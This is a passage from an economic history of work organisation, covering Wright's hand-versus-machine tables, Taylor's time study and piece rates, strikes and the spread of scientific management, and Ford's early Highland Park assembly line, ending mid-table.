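Each of Wright's pairs compares two different producers, rather than one firm before and after it changed. A factory that divided its work in 1850 and bought a steam engine in 1870 would therefore look the same in the tables as one that did both at the same time. To find out whether dividing the work mattered by itself, we would want a third producer of each product, one with divided work but no engine. Wright's agents did not look for one, because they were told to compare the most advanced factories with the most old-fashioned shops.

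Only about a quarter of the hand producers were still at work near the factories in the 1890s. For most of the others, the agents had to interview employers or workmen who had once made the article by hand, or else rely on old records. One case dated from 1813, and the hand figures were on average 27 years older than the machine figures. People may well remember the order of the tasks in their old trade but are less likely to remember how many minutes each one took.

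The products were not a random sample either. The staff left out bicycles, for example, because nobody had ever made them by hand, so the study lacks one of the industries in which Haydu found the reorganisation of machinists' work furthest advanced. The scaled times are also open to doubt. The tables multiply a shoemaker's work on one pair by a hundred, but with an order for 100 pairs he might have bought ready-made lasts too, or hired a boy to wax the thread.

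Even so, the hand shops show that owners did not need an engine to divide the work, so some could have divided it before they installed one. Steam and water together powered less than 3 per cent of hand tasks, yet many of the shops had divided their work. Atack and colleagues found that in hand shops with six to ten workers, the average worker did 17 per cent of the tasks, compared with 15 per cent in machine-method shops of the same size. There was some division of work even in shops with two or three workers.

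Atack and colleagues believe that this was the general pattern. In their deskilling paper, they say that the division of labour was growing well before steam and water power spread widely in the decades after the Civil War. They rely on earlier research for this because Wright's tables cannot show it. Census returns also support this view. In 1850, establishments with 16 or more workers already produced 49 per cent of manufacturing output, while only 17 per cent of manufacturing workers were in places that used steam.

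This comparison makes the gap look larger than it was, because many early factories ran on water. In an earlier draft, Atack and colleagues estimate that about 44 per cent of manufacturing workers in 1850 were in establishments with steam or water power. The evidence that division of labour alone raised productivity is also uncertain. The economist Kenneth Sokoloff found in 1984 that, as early as 1820, larger workshops without power were more productive than small ones. His result depends on an adjustment for the owner's own labour, and Margo has since argued that this adjustment has no good basis.

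Better transport may have encouraged both changes. Factories became more common in areas that gained a railway, which let factory owners sell to more people. This fits the common-cause explanation, which Wright's tables cannot rule out.

Atack and colleagues also cite their own work on the census and Ross Thomson's history of shoemaking, both of which found that steam power increased the division of labour. One reason is that running a machine was usually easier to learn than doing the same job by hand, so an employer could hire more people and give each of them a narrower job. Another is that steam favoured large plants, which had more people to divide the work among. Their census study found that steam raised output per worker more in large plants than in small ones.

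A firm could therefore divide its work, buy an engine and then divide the work again. The largest producers in Wright's tables fit this account. In machine-method plants with more than 100 workers, the average worker did about 4 per cent of the tasks. In hand shops of that size, the average worker did 23 per cent, although the agents found only seven such shops.

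## Taylor's system, step by step, 1880 to 1915

An owner who had divided the work and bought an engine could still find that the men set the pace. Frederick Taylor learned this at Midvale Steel around 1880, soon after the company made him gang boss over the lathes. He dismissed men, cut piece prices and trained newcomers to work faster. The machinists broke their machines and blamed him for making them run the machines too hard, until he began fining them for the damage. After about three years output had risen, and in many cases doubled, but Taylor hated the constant quarrelling. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, he recalled telling friends in the shop that in their place he would resist too.

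Taylor decided that the real problem was that managers did not know how long a job should take. The shop's records were little help, because they showed only the fastest the men had so far chosen to do it. His solution, which he dates to 1883 in *Shop Management* (1911), was to time each small part of a job with a stopwatch and add up the times. Most of the system he later sold to other firms follows from this idea.

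### From the stopwatch to the instruction card

Time study begins by breaking a job into elements. For a labourer who digs earth and wheels it away, these include filling the barrow, wheeling it, tipping it and walking back. An observer times each element over many trips. Taylor preferred to time a "first-class man" working at his best, and often paid him extra for it.

Elements are more useful than whole jobs because they recur. Suppose a barrow holds L cubic feet and the earth has to go D feet. The time to move a cubic yard, which is 27 cubic feet, is then

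[p + (27 ÷ L) × (a + b + d + f + (D ÷ 100) × (c + e))] ÷ (1 − P)

Here p is the time to loosen a cubic yard with a pick, a to fill the barrow, b to get ready to wheel, d to tip and turn, and f to put the barrow down and start shovelling again. Wheeling 100 feet takes c with a full barrow and e with an empty one. P is the share of the day spent on rest and unavoidable delay, about 27 per cent in Taylor's example. If the next job has a longer trip, the office changes the distance, D, without timing anyone again.

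Some elements were too short to time individually. Loading pig iron onto a truck has four elements: picking up the bar, walking, dropping it and returning. An observer can time three in a row, starting from a different element each time. Adding the four totals and dividing by three gives the time for the full cycle, and subtracting any one total from that gives the time for the element it left out. Timing two in a row does not work, because the first and third totals add up to the full cycle, as do the second and fourth, so one of the four totals adds no information. Carl Barth, the best mathematician among Taylor's assistants, found that in general the number of elements timed together must share no factor greater than one with the number in the cycle.

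The next step was to drop useless motions. Taylor recommended studying ten or fifteen skilled men, preferably at different firms, and joining the quickest version of each motion into one standard series. The series needed a trial before anyone could rely on it, because possibly nobody had ever worked in exactly that way, and a quick way of picking up a part may leave it badly placed for the next motion.

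Timings were of little use unless tools and conditions stayed the same. At Bethlehem Steel, where Taylor worked from 1898 to 1901, labourers brought their own shovels, and the same shovel might hold 30 pounds of iron ore but less than 4 pounds of fine coal. Taylor's experiments suggested that a good man shovelled the most in a day when each load weighed about 21 pounds, so the company bought eight to ten kinds of shovel for different materials. In machine shops, Taylor standardised the cutting tools and the tightness of the belts. He preferred uniformly second-rate tools to a mixture of good and bad ones, because he thought men would set their pace by the worst.

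The allowances were the least scientific part. Taylor admitted that rest and delays were among the hardest things to time. Someone also had to decide how far above the average man's pace to set the task. Taylor usually set it for a first-class man, but advised aiming high in Philadelphia, where skilled workers were plentiful, and perhaps lower in a small country town. The "standard time" therefore depended partly on how easily the firm could replace workers who failed to meet it.

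The result went onto an instruction card. For a lathe job, the card listed the drawing, the tools and jigs, where to start each cut, how deep to go, how many cuts to take, the speed and feed, the time allowed and the pay. Taylor wrote one for overhauling boilers at Midvale after his assistant had tried and failed. He did the whole job himself while timing it, and found that much of the time went on working in cramped positions. He had pads made for the men's elbows, knees and hips, and wrote several pages of typed instructions giving the order of work and the number of every tool. By his account, the cost of overhauling a set of boilers fell from $62 to $11.

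### Eight bosses and a penalty for nine forgings

The cards came from a planning department, which laid out each man's work at least a day ahead. Taylor wanted this department to run the whole factory, and wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop". He also split the old foreman's job among eight "functional foremen", each of whom gave every workman orders about one part of the work.

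| Boss | Based in | What he dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Route clerk | Planning room | The order of jobs and the path of each piece through the shop |
| Instruction card clerk | Planning room | Tools, cuts, speeds, feeds and times |
| Time and cost clerk | Planning room | Records of hours, pay and costs |
| Disciplinarian | Planning room | Lateness, disobedience and disputes |
| Gang boss | Shop | Getting the next piece ready and setting it in the machine |
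| Speed boss | Shop | Making sure the man used the tool, speed and feed on the card |
| Inspector | Shop | Quality |
| Repair boss | Shop | Care of the machines |

All this looked expensive, but Taylor argued that, apart from the time study, the men had already been doing most of the planning, and doing it badly. He had often seen a machinist stop his machine to look for the foreman and then walk round the shop looking for his next job.

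The planning also let the firm hire men at lower wages. When Taylor left Bethlehem, former labourers made up about 95 per cent of the men on the bonus system who ran roughing machines, which take the first heavy cuts, and about 25 per cent of those who ran finishing machines. Taylor regarded this as promotion for the labourers, and expected displaced machinists to become bosses or move to harder work. He was following Babbage's rule of paying only for the skill each job needs, and could apply it to varied work because the office supplied the knowledge the men lacked.

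Taylor used pay to get workers to follow the instruction card. In 1884 he tried his differential piece rate on a steel forging that Midvale's machinists had been turning at four or five a day, for 50 cents each. He concluded from his timings that ten were possible. He offered 35 cents apiece to a man who turned ten in a day and 25 cents apiece to one who turned fewer. A man who turned nine therefore earned $2.25, less than the $2.50 he used to get for five, while a man who turned ten earned $3.50.

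Taylor put the cost of running the lathe at $3.37 a day. The combined cost of the lathe and wages fell from $1.17 to 69 cents per forging. Only 15 cents of this saving came from wages, and the other 34 cents or so came from spreading the cost of the lathe over twice as many forgings. An expensive machine therefore gave its owner a reason to take control of the pace of work. In this case, the machine came before the reorganisation.

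In 1893 the company mistakenly replaced the differential with a flat 25 cents, and output fell to between six and eight a day. The change also cut pay for a full day's work from $3.50 to $2.50, which might have slowed the men under any system, but Taylor considered the drop in output the best possible proof of his scheme. His colleague Henry Gantt devised a milder version, which guaranteed the ordinary day's wage and added a bonus for finishing the task.

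### Turning a machinist's judgement into a calculation

Each time a machinist starts a cut, he must choose a speed and a feed. If he goes too fast, the tool soon goes blunt, and if he goes too slowly, he wastes time. Taylor began to study this choice at Midvale in the fall of 1880, using a large boring mill to cut locomotive tyres into chips. He expected the work to take six months, but it lasted about 26 years.

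By Taylor's count, the team recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments, cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel, and spent $150,000 to $200,000. They found twelve variables that mattered. To measure the effect of one, they had to hold the other eleven steady, which Taylor said was much harder than the measurement itself. He gave the size of the effect for nine of the twelve.

| What changes | From | To | Cutting speed rises |
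|---|---|---|---|
| Metal being cut | Semi-hardened steel or chilled iron | Very soft steel | 100 times |
| Steel of the tool | Tempered carbon steel | Best high-speed steel | 7 times |
| Shape of the cutting edge | Thread tool | Broad-nosed tool | 6 times |
| Thickness of the shaving | 3/16 inch | 1/64 inch | 3.5 times |
| Cooling | Dry | Heavy stream of water | 1.41 times |
| Depth of the cut | 1/2 inch | 1/8 inch | 1.36 times |
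| Time between regrindings | 90 minutes | 20 minutes | 1.20 times |
| Vibration | Tool chatters | Tool runs smoothly | 1.15 times |
| Angle of the cutting edge | 68 degrees | 61 degrees | 1.02 times |

The other three were the diameter of the piece, the pressure of the shaving on the tool, and the machine's power and available settings.

The best choice is not obvious even to a skilled machinist. A shaving of 1/64 inch allows 3.5 times the cutting speed of one of 3/16 inch but is only a twelfth as thick, so the slow, thick cut removes metal about 3.4 times as fast, provided the machine is powerful enough. Tool wear is just as hard to judge by eye. One of Taylor's formulas is V = 90 ÷ T^(1/8), where V is the cutting speed and T is how long the tool lasts. If the machinist runs the lathe 20 per cent faster, the tool lasts less than a quarter as long.

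High-speed steel came out of the same work. Taylor and the metallurgist Maunsel White were testing tool steels at Bethlehem to pick one as the standard when they discovered a new heat treatment. Tools treated this way could cut at 60 feet a minute, compared with 12 for the best carbon steel.

The formulas alone were no use on the shop floor, because a good mathematician needed two to six hours to work out one speed and feed, longer than most of the jobs took. Taylor offered the problem to several well-known mathematicians, who told him that with twelve variables he could only proceed by trial and error. In 1884 George Sinclair helped him find a slow solution using overlaid curves, and Gantt later found a quicker one. Around 1900 Barth, with Gantt's help, made a slide rule that solved the whole problem. Taylor presented the research to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in December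 1906, in a 248-page paper.

A slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths, because its scales are logarithmic. In logarithms, the formula for tool wear is log V = log 90 − ⅛ log T, which a user can solve by lining up two scales. Barth's slide rules had several sliding scales, and each rule suited one type of machine. Taylor wrote that any good mechanic could get an answer in under half a minute without understanding the mathematics.

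Taylor tested the method at a firm that had been building the same machine for ten to fifteen years. The superintendent picked an average lathe, run by a good mechanic who had worked on it for over a decade. Taylor's team finished the same kinds of parts between two and a half and nine times as fast. They had also reshaped the tools and changed the pulleys that drove the lathe, so the slide rule accounts for only part of the gain. Even if the mechanic had known how to make all those changes, he did not have the authority to make all of them himself.

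This is one of the clearest cases of codification in factory history. Machinists' feel for speed and feed became formulas, and the formulas became a slide rule that someone with less training could use. Codifying the skill did not settle who would control its use. A firm could have given every machinist a slide rule and left the decision to him, and Taylor mentioned that machinists who knew no mathematics used the rules every day. In his full system, however, a specialist in the planning room used the rule and sent the machinist the answer on a card.

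The rule also covered only part of the job. Someone still had to clamp the piece, measure it, notice when something went wrong, and judge how hard the metal was, which mattered more than anything else in the table. In the shop with the test lathe, Taylor found that better hand work often saved more time than faster cutting.

### The pig-iron story

Taylor's most famous example involved almost no equipment. In 1899 labourers at Bethlehem Steel were loading pig iron the company had sold, carrying it in 92-pound bars up a plank into railway cars. They each averaged 12.5 long tons a day (a long ton is 2,240 pounds) and earned $1.15. Taylor decided that a first-class man should load about 47.5 tons a day. He picked a labourer he called Schmidt, offered him $1.85 a day, and had a man with a watch tell him when to lift, walk and sit down.

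By Taylor's account Schmidt loaded 47.5 tons on his first day and hardly ever fell short afterwards. The labour cost per ton then works out as follows:

Before: $1.15 ÷ 12.5 = 9.2 cents

After: $1.85 ÷ 47.5 = 3.9 cents

Schmidt did 3.8 times the work for 1.6 times the pay.

The historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni checked the story against archival records and published their findings in 1974. Schmidt was a real labourer named Henry Noll, but the task set for him had little scientific basis. Taylor's assistants had watched ten hand-picked men load iron at top speed for a short time, at a rate equal to about 75 tons per man per day. They then took off 40 per cent for rest and delays, which left 45 tons. They had not based the 40 per cent on any measurement of fatigue. Wrege and later co-authors found more places where Taylor's published account embellished the records.

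Taylor gave a different account in *The Principles of Scientific Management*, where the task is based on a law, discovered by Barth, that a man handling 92-pound bars can be under load for only 43 per cent of the day (42 per cent in a footnote). Taylor invited doubters to check his arithmetic. At 47.5 tons, a man carries 1,156 bars in a ten-hour day. The average distance was 36 feet, and at Taylor's walking pace of 0.006 minutes a foot, carrying the bars takes 250 minutes, which is the whole 42 per cent. Walking back takes another 250. That leaves about 100 minutes, or five seconds a bar, to stoop, lift the bar, drop it and take all the sitting rests. Taylor added that many of the men ran part of the way, which would have saved some time, but most of their "rest" must have been the walk back to the pile.

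Taylor's two books disagree about the pig-iron handler. In one he describes the ideal handler as an ox, "heavy both mentally and physically", while in the other Schmidt, his example of a good handler, weighs about 130 pounds. Schmidt was also building his own house before and after work, which suggests he was not too stupid to pace himself. Taylor first wrote that other labourers had persuaded or frightened many of the early recruits into giving up the job, but he left this out of the later version.

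The savings Taylor claimed for Bethlehem's whole yard need similar care. He reported that the cost of handling a ton fell from 7.2 to 3.3 cents, including the pay of all the clerks, teachers and time-study men. But the labourers' wages alone, $1.88 for 59 tons, come to 3.2 cents a ton. The remaining tenth of a cent, multiplied by the tonnage implied by his total saving of $36,417.69, would have covered about $1,000 of planning and supervision a year, less than the combined pay of two labourers.

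Taylor's study of women who inspected steel balls for bicycle bearings is better documented. After he shortened the day from 10½ to 8½ hours, added breaks and introduced piecework, 35 inspectors did the work of 120, or 3.4 times as much each. In the later book he gave most of the credit to replacing women with slow reactions. But his earlier figures follow ten experienced inspectors who stayed throughout, and their daily output rose 2.4-fold. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from changes in how the women worked rather than from replacing inspectors, which makes a stronger case for scientific management than Taylor's own explanation.

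### Motion study

Frank Gilbreth, a building contractor who had trained as a bricklayer, focused more on workers' movements than on timing them. A bricklayer bent down for every brick, lifting his own 150 pounds or so about a thousand times a day to pick up a five-pound brick. Gilbreth built a scaffold that rose with the wall and kept bricks and mortar at a convenient height. A labourer sorted the bricks beforehand and stacked them on a frame with the best edge up, so the bricklayer did not have to turn each one over and inspect it. Softer mortar let him press the brick into place without tapping it. The bricklayer also learned to take a brick with one hand while taking mortar with the other.

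Gilbreth cut the motions per brick from eighteen to five. On one factory wall, his men averaged 350 bricks an hour, compared with 120 by the usual methods in that area. But these were selected men, and the figure excludes the extra time of the labourers who sorted bricks and raised the scaffold, so the saving in total labour was smaller than these rates suggest.

From about 1912, Gilbreth and his wife Lillian, a psychologist, filmed people at work with a fast-moving clock in the picture. Going through the film frame by frame, they could see the path of each motion and how long it took. They later sorted hand work into about seventeen elementary motions, such as "search", "grasp" and "position", and called them therbligs, which is roughly their surname backwards.

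The Gilbreths wanted motion study to remove unnecessary motions, which would also save time. Taylor treated it as much the same thing as time study, but someone with a stopwatch can find that a bricklayer takes two seconds to turn a brick over without asking why he has to turn it. The stopwatch was also more useful for setting a pace that the worker had to meet, which is one reason it caused more conflict.

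Motion study comes closer than time study to preparing a job for a machine. An inflexible machine cannot search for a part or choose between two, so it needs every part to arrive in the same position. Gilbreth's frame presented bricks to the bricklayer in this way, and the labourer who stacked them now had to judge which edge was best. Bricklaying stayed a hand trade on most building sites for at least another century, so even a thorough analysis of a job's motions does not mean a machine will soon take it over.

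### Was the instruction card a program?

Taylor approved of machines that replaced hand labour. He called machinery the greatest cause of rising output in the previous hundred years, and thought consumers had received most of the benefit. He dismissed the fear of unemployment by pointing to shoemaking, where machines had made shoes so cheap that the industry employed more men than before. The example shows little about what happened to individual shoemakers. But Taylor wanted time study to make people work faster on the machines they already had, and sometimes with no machine, and he did not present it as a way to prepare jobs for machines.

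For lathe work, Taylor's instruction card was somewhat like a computer program. It gave the order of the cuts, the tool, the depth, the speed and the feed. Engineers half a century later needed all of these to control machine tools with coded instructions.

The work also required much that the card left out. The card specified where to start a cut, but the worker guided the tool, measured the result and dealt with hard spots in the metal. Even with a skilled worker, the card was not enough by itself. Taylor thought that many men would ignore it if left alone, so he put a speed boss beside them, and someone in the planning room sorted out any difficulties. Some of what the card contained, such as the bonus, would be of no use to a machine.

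The comparison is weaker still for manual labour. The man with the watch told Schmidt when to lift, walk and sit, much as a program would. But the magnet cranes that steelworks began using to move iron in the early 1900s picked up many bars at once and did not reproduce a labourer's steps or rests. Automatic screw machines were already controlled by the shape of their cams, the rotating parts that moved the tools, and toolmakers had worked out those shapes without Taylor's cards.

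Taylor's system also suited different factories from those where automation would first be profitable. He developed it largely in shops that made a great variety of things, where a man might get a new job every day and the planning room had to write a new card for it. A machine built for any one of those jobs would have stood idle most of the year. In *Shop Management*, he wrote that a works with a simple, uniform product hardly needed such an elaborate organisation and could do well under one strong manager with a few low-paid assistants.

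## Resistance to Taylor's system and how far it spread, 1911 to 1945

The best-known strike against Taylor's methods took place at the Watertown Arsenal near Boston, where the US Army made gun carriages. Carl Barth, who had designed Taylor's slide rules, began installing the system there in June 1909. According to Drury's *Scientific Management* (1915), Barth spent about two years on the plant's machinery and organisation before the arsenal offered its first bonus in May 1911.

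### The walkout at Watertown

In the foundry, moulders packed damp sand around a pattern, then removed the pattern to leave a hollow for the molten metal. They judged by feel how damp the sand should be and how hard to pack it. On 10 August 1911 Dwight Merrick, a time-study expert who was not a moulder, used a stopwatch to time one of them making a mould. The moulders met that evening and wrote a petition in which they called the practice humiliating and "un-American in principle".

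The walkout began the next day when a moulder refused to work while being timed with a stopwatch, as Aitken recounts in *Scientific Management in Action*. The commanding officer dismissed him, and the other moulders left with him. They came back about a week later.

General William Crozier, the army's Chief of Ordnance, suspected that union leaders had stirred up the men. That spring the machinists' union had fought a plan to bring the system to the Rock Island arsenal, and its president had sent out an alarming circular. But the petition was about the stopwatch. In *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, the historian Daniel Nelson (1974) points out that the experts timed the Watertown men before making the other changes that were supposed to come first, and concludes that the men struck against one feature of the system rather than the whole of it.

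The arsenal kept its bonus plan after the strike. Merrick's office found the time a job required and added two thirds, so a 30-minute job got an allowance of 50 minutes. The worker received half a minute's extra pay for each minute he saved. If he finished in 30 minutes, he earned a third more than his day rate, and if he took longer than 50 minutes, he still got the day rate.

Machinists on bonus jobs earned an average of 24 per cent above the day rate, which implies that they took about 34 minutes on a job timed by stopwatch at 30. Crozier also compared about sixty jobs that men had done both with and without the bonus, and found that output per man was about two and a half times as high with it. If both figures held for the same jobs, the labour cost of each piece fell by about half.

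These figures cover either the whole arsenal or its machine shop, where Barth had also improved the equipment. Drury gives none for the moulders alone. Only 210 of the 600 employees did any bonus work in May 1913. A month later most of the workforce petitioned to end the system, although nobody had lost his job over it. Drury, who thought well of scientific management, doubted that the petition expressed the men's real feelings.

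### Congress bans the stopwatch

Ten days after the walkout, the House of Representatives set up a special committee under William B. Wilson, a former official of the miners' union. It held hearings from October 1911 to February 1912, and Taylor testified for more than twelve hours over four days. He told the committee that scientific management was "a complete mental revolution" among both workers and managers, rather than the stopwatch, the bonus or any other device.

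This was partly a defence against what employers were doing in Taylor's name. Wilson's seven-page *Report* (1912) for the committee cautiously approved some features of the system, condemned others and recommended no legislation.

The unions kept up the pressure, and on 3 March 1915 Congress barred the army and navy from spending money on timing workers or paying them bonuses. The ban took effect that July, and Congress renewed it until 1949. It did not cover Barth's work on tools, scheduling and stores, so an arsenal could legally keep much of Taylor's system.

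### Did management take over the craftsman's knowledge?

Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, investigated scientific management for the federal Commission on Industrial Relations in 1915. He visited 35 shops with two advisers, one from management and one from the unions, and published his findings as *Scientific Management and Labor*. The shops differed widely from one another and from what Taylor had described. Many employers had adopted stopwatch timing and bonus pay but skipped the slower work of improving the shop. Time study still depended on judgement, as it had under Taylor.

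Hoxie's most serious finding was that, even in shops that followed Taylor closely, managers used time study to learn what craftsmen knew, and could then divide the work and teach each part to a newcomer. Craftsmen became easier to replace, and their unions lost bargaining power.

Taylor had already answered the charge that his system degraded skill. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, he compared the modern surgeon with the frontiersman, who had to be his own doctor, builder, farmer and soldier. Taylor argued that the surgeon does fewer things and learns them from teachers who show him the best known method, yet nobody thinks his work is narrower or less skilled than the frontiersman's. Frank Gilbreth made the same comparison with surgeons and dentists.

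The comparison with a surgeon shows that specialising can deepen a skill, but it fits Taylor's machinist poorly. A surgeon trains for years and decides for himself what to do when he finds something unexpected. Taylor's machinist got his speeds and feeds from an office, and at Bethlehem he was often a former labourer.

Most factories did not go nearly this far. Drawing on the firms that left records, Nelson (1992) concludes in *A Mental Revolution* that scientific management did not change how much skill production required. It did reduce worker autonomy, especially where managers used time studies to set piece rates or schedules. Only a small minority of plants also gave workers individual instruction cards, which reduced autonomy further. So Hoxie may have been right about what the full system would do to craftsmen, though few of them worked under it.

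### How many factories adopted it

Nelson counted 181 American factories where Taylor's associates introduced scientific management between 1901 and 1915. C. Bertrand Thompson, a Harvard instructor who visited many of the plants, knew of 120 factories with about 43,000 workers. Taylor guessed in 1914 that 150,000 to 200,000 people worked under the system. Even his higher figure was less than 3 per cent of the roughly seven million wage earners in American factories at the time.

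Few of these factories had the whole system. The consultants spent most of their time on machines, tools, production schedules, the routes materials took through the plant, and cost records. Nelson estimates that at least half of the employees in the 181 factories were "essentially onlookers", whose work did not change. The table combines his findings in that book with those in Nelson (1995), *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise, 1890-1940*.

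| Part of the system | Use in the 181 factories |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, routing, tools and records | The main work of the consultants |
| Time and motion study | Never carried out in a third of them |
| Individual instruction cards | A small minority |
| Functional foremen | Few |

The count leaves out employers who borrowed one of Taylor's techniques without hiring any of his associates. In 1913 the Firestone tyre company gave a stopwatch to an employee with no experience of time study. He timed the tyre workers for a day and decided that they earned too much. Firestone cut the piece rates, and the men went on strike.

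Time study and incentive pay spread much further after Taylor's death in 1915, mainly in large firms. A 1928 survey found incentive pay in 6 per cent of companies with up to 50 employees and in 56 per cent of those with more than 3,500. But most time-study men in large companies only set rates. At Western Electric, which made telephone equipment, a separate planning department chose the machinery and methods.

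Workers still hid how fast they could work, as they had from Taylor at Midvale, even when managers timed them with stopwatches. Stanley Mathewson studied American workers in 1928 and found that holding back output to protect pay or jobs was widespread, at General Motors and Westinghouse as well as in smaller and less modern plants.

The chemical company Du Pont set up an efficiency department in 1911, after its general manager read Taylor's book. It closed the department in 1914, after functional foremanship had apparently caused several serious accidents in a dynamite-mixing plant and the department had failed to show large savings. The company tried again in 1928, and during the Depression its industrial engineering staff grew from 28 to more than 200. But by 1938 its incentive plans covered only a quarter of employees.

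### Bedaux and the spread abroad

Charles Bedaux, a French immigrant to the United States, built a large consulting business by selling a simpler product than Taylor's. He measured all work in a unit he called the B, which was one minute of combined work and rest, with more rest for harder jobs. A normal worker was supposed to produce 60 Bs an hour and a good one 80. The bonus started above 60, and the worker usually got three quarters of it. A worker who reached 80 therefore produced a third more than normal for a quarter more pay.

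Many workers started far below 60. In one group at British American Tobacco in 1929, the average rose from 23 Bs an hour before the system to about 40 in the week on record. Their output had risen by about 70 per cent, but on average they were still well short of a bonus.

Steven Kreis reports in a chapter of *A Mental Revolution* that 3 plants worldwide had used the Bedaux system or were installing it in 1918, and 632 in 1931. He drew on the records of Bedaux's British company. Bedaux's engineers rarely reorganised an entire plant, and they finished nearly half of their British jobs within a year. British workers stopped work over the system at least 36 times between 1929 and 1939. The Bedaux name became so unpopular that the company told an engineer at the Joseph Lucas works never to mention it.

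In France, the carmaker Louis Renault let a subordinate try time study, instruction cards and a planning department in two shops in 1907. Production soon doubled, but Renault thought the reforms were too expensive to extend. After visiting Taylor a few years later, he brought in time study abruptly and without most of the preparation. His workers went on strike, and in 1913 they struck again for six weeks.

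The First World War did more to spread scientific management in France than Taylor's writings had, because factories had to produce more with scarce labour and materials. In Germany, Taylor's ideas became part of a wider "rationalisation" movement in the 1920s, which also included economic planning and agreements between firms to control their markets.

The Soviet Union gave scientific management more official support than any other country did, but perhaps benefited from it the least. Lenin favoured Taylor's ideas, and in 1920 Alexei Gastev, a metalworker and revolutionary who had worked in Paris factories, won state backing for an Institute of Labour. Yet Gastev, who was imprisoned in 1938, complained in 1927 that directors, engineers, foremen and workers all opposed management experts. Walter Polakov, an American consultant who spent 18 months in the country around 1930, found that time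 and motion study was little known there.

### Why some unions came to accept time study

Union leaders had objected above all to employers setting the pace alone and cutting the pay rate once workers met that pace. After Taylor's death, his followers formally endorsed collective bargaining, which gave unions a way to challenge both. The Amalgamated Clothing Workers agreed to production standards around 1920 on condition that it had a say in them. In 1941 the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union set up its own engineering department, which could check an employer's timings.

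French union leaders came to accept scientific management during the war, when the government combined it with labour reforms. Nelson adds that European unions in the 1920s wanted American living standards, and that employers had become more careful in using the stopwatch. The unions were also losing strength, so some of this acceptance may have been resignation. In Britain, the Trades Union Congress told its members to fight the Bedaux system and to try to change it where they could not defeat it.

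Acceptance did not always last. In the 1930s, protests in the American car and tyre industries forced companies to cut back or abandon much of their industrial engineering. Some car firms therefore had less freedom to time work with stopwatches shortly before large-scale automation began in Detroit.

### Which parts could have mattered for automation

Too few factories adopted Taylor's full system for later automation to have depended on it. As Taylor had expected, the system also had limited appeal at first for managers of mass-production plants. If automation depended on any part of the system, it must have been one that spread more widely.

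Scheduling and routing are the most likely candidates. Nelson finds that better routing reduced the need for gangs of labourers and encouraged firms to buy machinery for moving materials. Once parts follow a regular path, an engineer can see where a conveyor should go. At Du Pont, the engineers who timed jobs also rearranged work areas and installed handling equipment.

The case for time study is weaker. An owner could use it to work out how much labour a machine would save, but at Western Electric the people who did the time studies did not choose the machines. Bedaux's engineers did sometimes recommend new equipment. A Glasgow biscuit maker bought £12,000 of machinery on their advice and ended up losing about £2,000 a year.

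Drury suggested in 1915 that reorganising work could lead directly to mechanising it. He noticed that few firms coached workers in every motion. He thought one reason was that, once a job was simple and standard enough for such coaching, "it is frequently possible to substitute machines". Detailed control of a worker's motions would then be a brief stage before mechanisation, or one that a firm could skip. Drury gave no examples of jobs where this had happened.

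Taylor did not invent all the parts of his system that may have helped. American engineers were already publishing methods for planning production and tracking costs in the 1880s, and German manufacturers used several similar techniques before they had heard of him.

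## Ford's assembly line and the electric factory, 1908 to 1930

The Ford Motor Company opened its Highland Park factory, just outside Detroit, on 1 January 1910, more than three years before the factory had a moving assembly line. Much of the factory's rise in productivity came in those first years. Nye reports in *What Was the Assembly Line?* that the number of cars made per worker almost doubled in 1911.

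### What Ford changed before the line moved

In 1909 Henry Ford announced that his company would build only the Model T, which it had introduced the year before. Engineers could then set up a machine for one part and leave it that way for years. They still made more than 100 design changes a month in 1913, though the engine, transmission and magneto stayed much the same. Some changes removed work altogether. Weber, in *The Moving Assembly Line Turns 100*, describes how engineers lengthened a beam at the rear of the frame so that nobody had to bolt on a separate bracket, which saved about a minute per car.

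Depending on one model was risky. When Ford replaced the Model T in 1927, it shut down its assembly lines for months to retool, and its output that year fell by about three quarters.

Ford also insisted on interchangeable parts, which the armouries had taken decades to achieve. They matter more on a line than at a bench, because an assembler who stops to file a part holds up everyone after him. The company got the accuracy it needed partly by giving each machine a single job. Henry Ford said in the 1920s that only about a tenth of the factory's tools were special, and that the rest were ordinary machines adjusted for one part. With a fixture on the machine, a worker could load, start and unload it without knowing how to set it up.

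Better machines raised output substantially. According to Assembly Magazine, presses that drilled many holes at once let one man do eight to twelve times as much, and a new type of lathe raised a worker's output of flywheels from 25 to 60 a day. Other carmakers assembled radiators slowly by hand, while a machine at Ford joined 45 or 50 tubes and their fins in one operation.

By the early 1920s, some of Ford's machines needed a worker only to load them. Two men had once dipped rear axles in a tank of enamel by hand. Later, one man hung each axle on a moving chain, which carried it over the tank. The tank rose, coated the axle and sank, and the chain took the axle to a drying oven. The cycle took 13 seconds.

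Most factories grouped machines by type, with all the drills in one place and all the lathes in another. Ford's engineers put them in the order each part needed them. This cut the distance an engine block travelled from 4,000 feet to 334, and the number of half-finished blocks on hand by more than 85 per cent. It also eliminated over twenty jobs for men who pushed hand trucks. Once the next machine was only a few feet away, a metal slide could often deliver the part.

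None of this required a moving assembly line, but it made one much easier to build. It also changed whom Ford could hire. The company had started with machinists and could not find enough of them. Henry Ford later reported that 43 per cent of the jobs in his factory took no more than a day to learn.

### The line of 1913 and 1914

Two journalists recorded what happened next at Ford's Highland Park factory in unusual detail. Horace Arnold wrote about it for The Engineering Magazine, and after he died Fay Faurote finished the work as a book in 1915, according to The Henry Ford's *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (2021).

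Ford's managers began with the magneto, which supplied the spark for the engine. One man at a bench took about 20 minutes to assemble one. In April 1913 they spread the job over 29 men in a row, each of whom did one small part and passed the magneto on. In a passage quoted in Automobile and American Life's *The Genesis of Mass Production at Highland Park* (2014), Arnold and Faurote give the output as 132 an hour. The labour in each magneto was therefore

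29 × 60 ÷ 132 = 13.2 minutes

The managers then raised the line by eight inches so that the men did not have to stoop, and used a chain to move the magnetos. They ran the chain at 60 inches a minute, which was too fast, and at 18, which was too slow, before settling on 44. In the end 14 men made 1,335 magnetos in an eight-hour day, or one for every five minutes of labour.

They used the same approach for the chassis, which is the car without its body.

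| Stage | Date | Labour per unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Magneto** | | |
| One man does the whole job | Before April 1913 | 20 min |
| 29 men in a row | April 1913 | 13 min 10 s |
| Line raised eight inches | 1914 | 7 min |
| Chain at the best speed, 14 men | 1914 | 5 min |
| **Chassis** | | |
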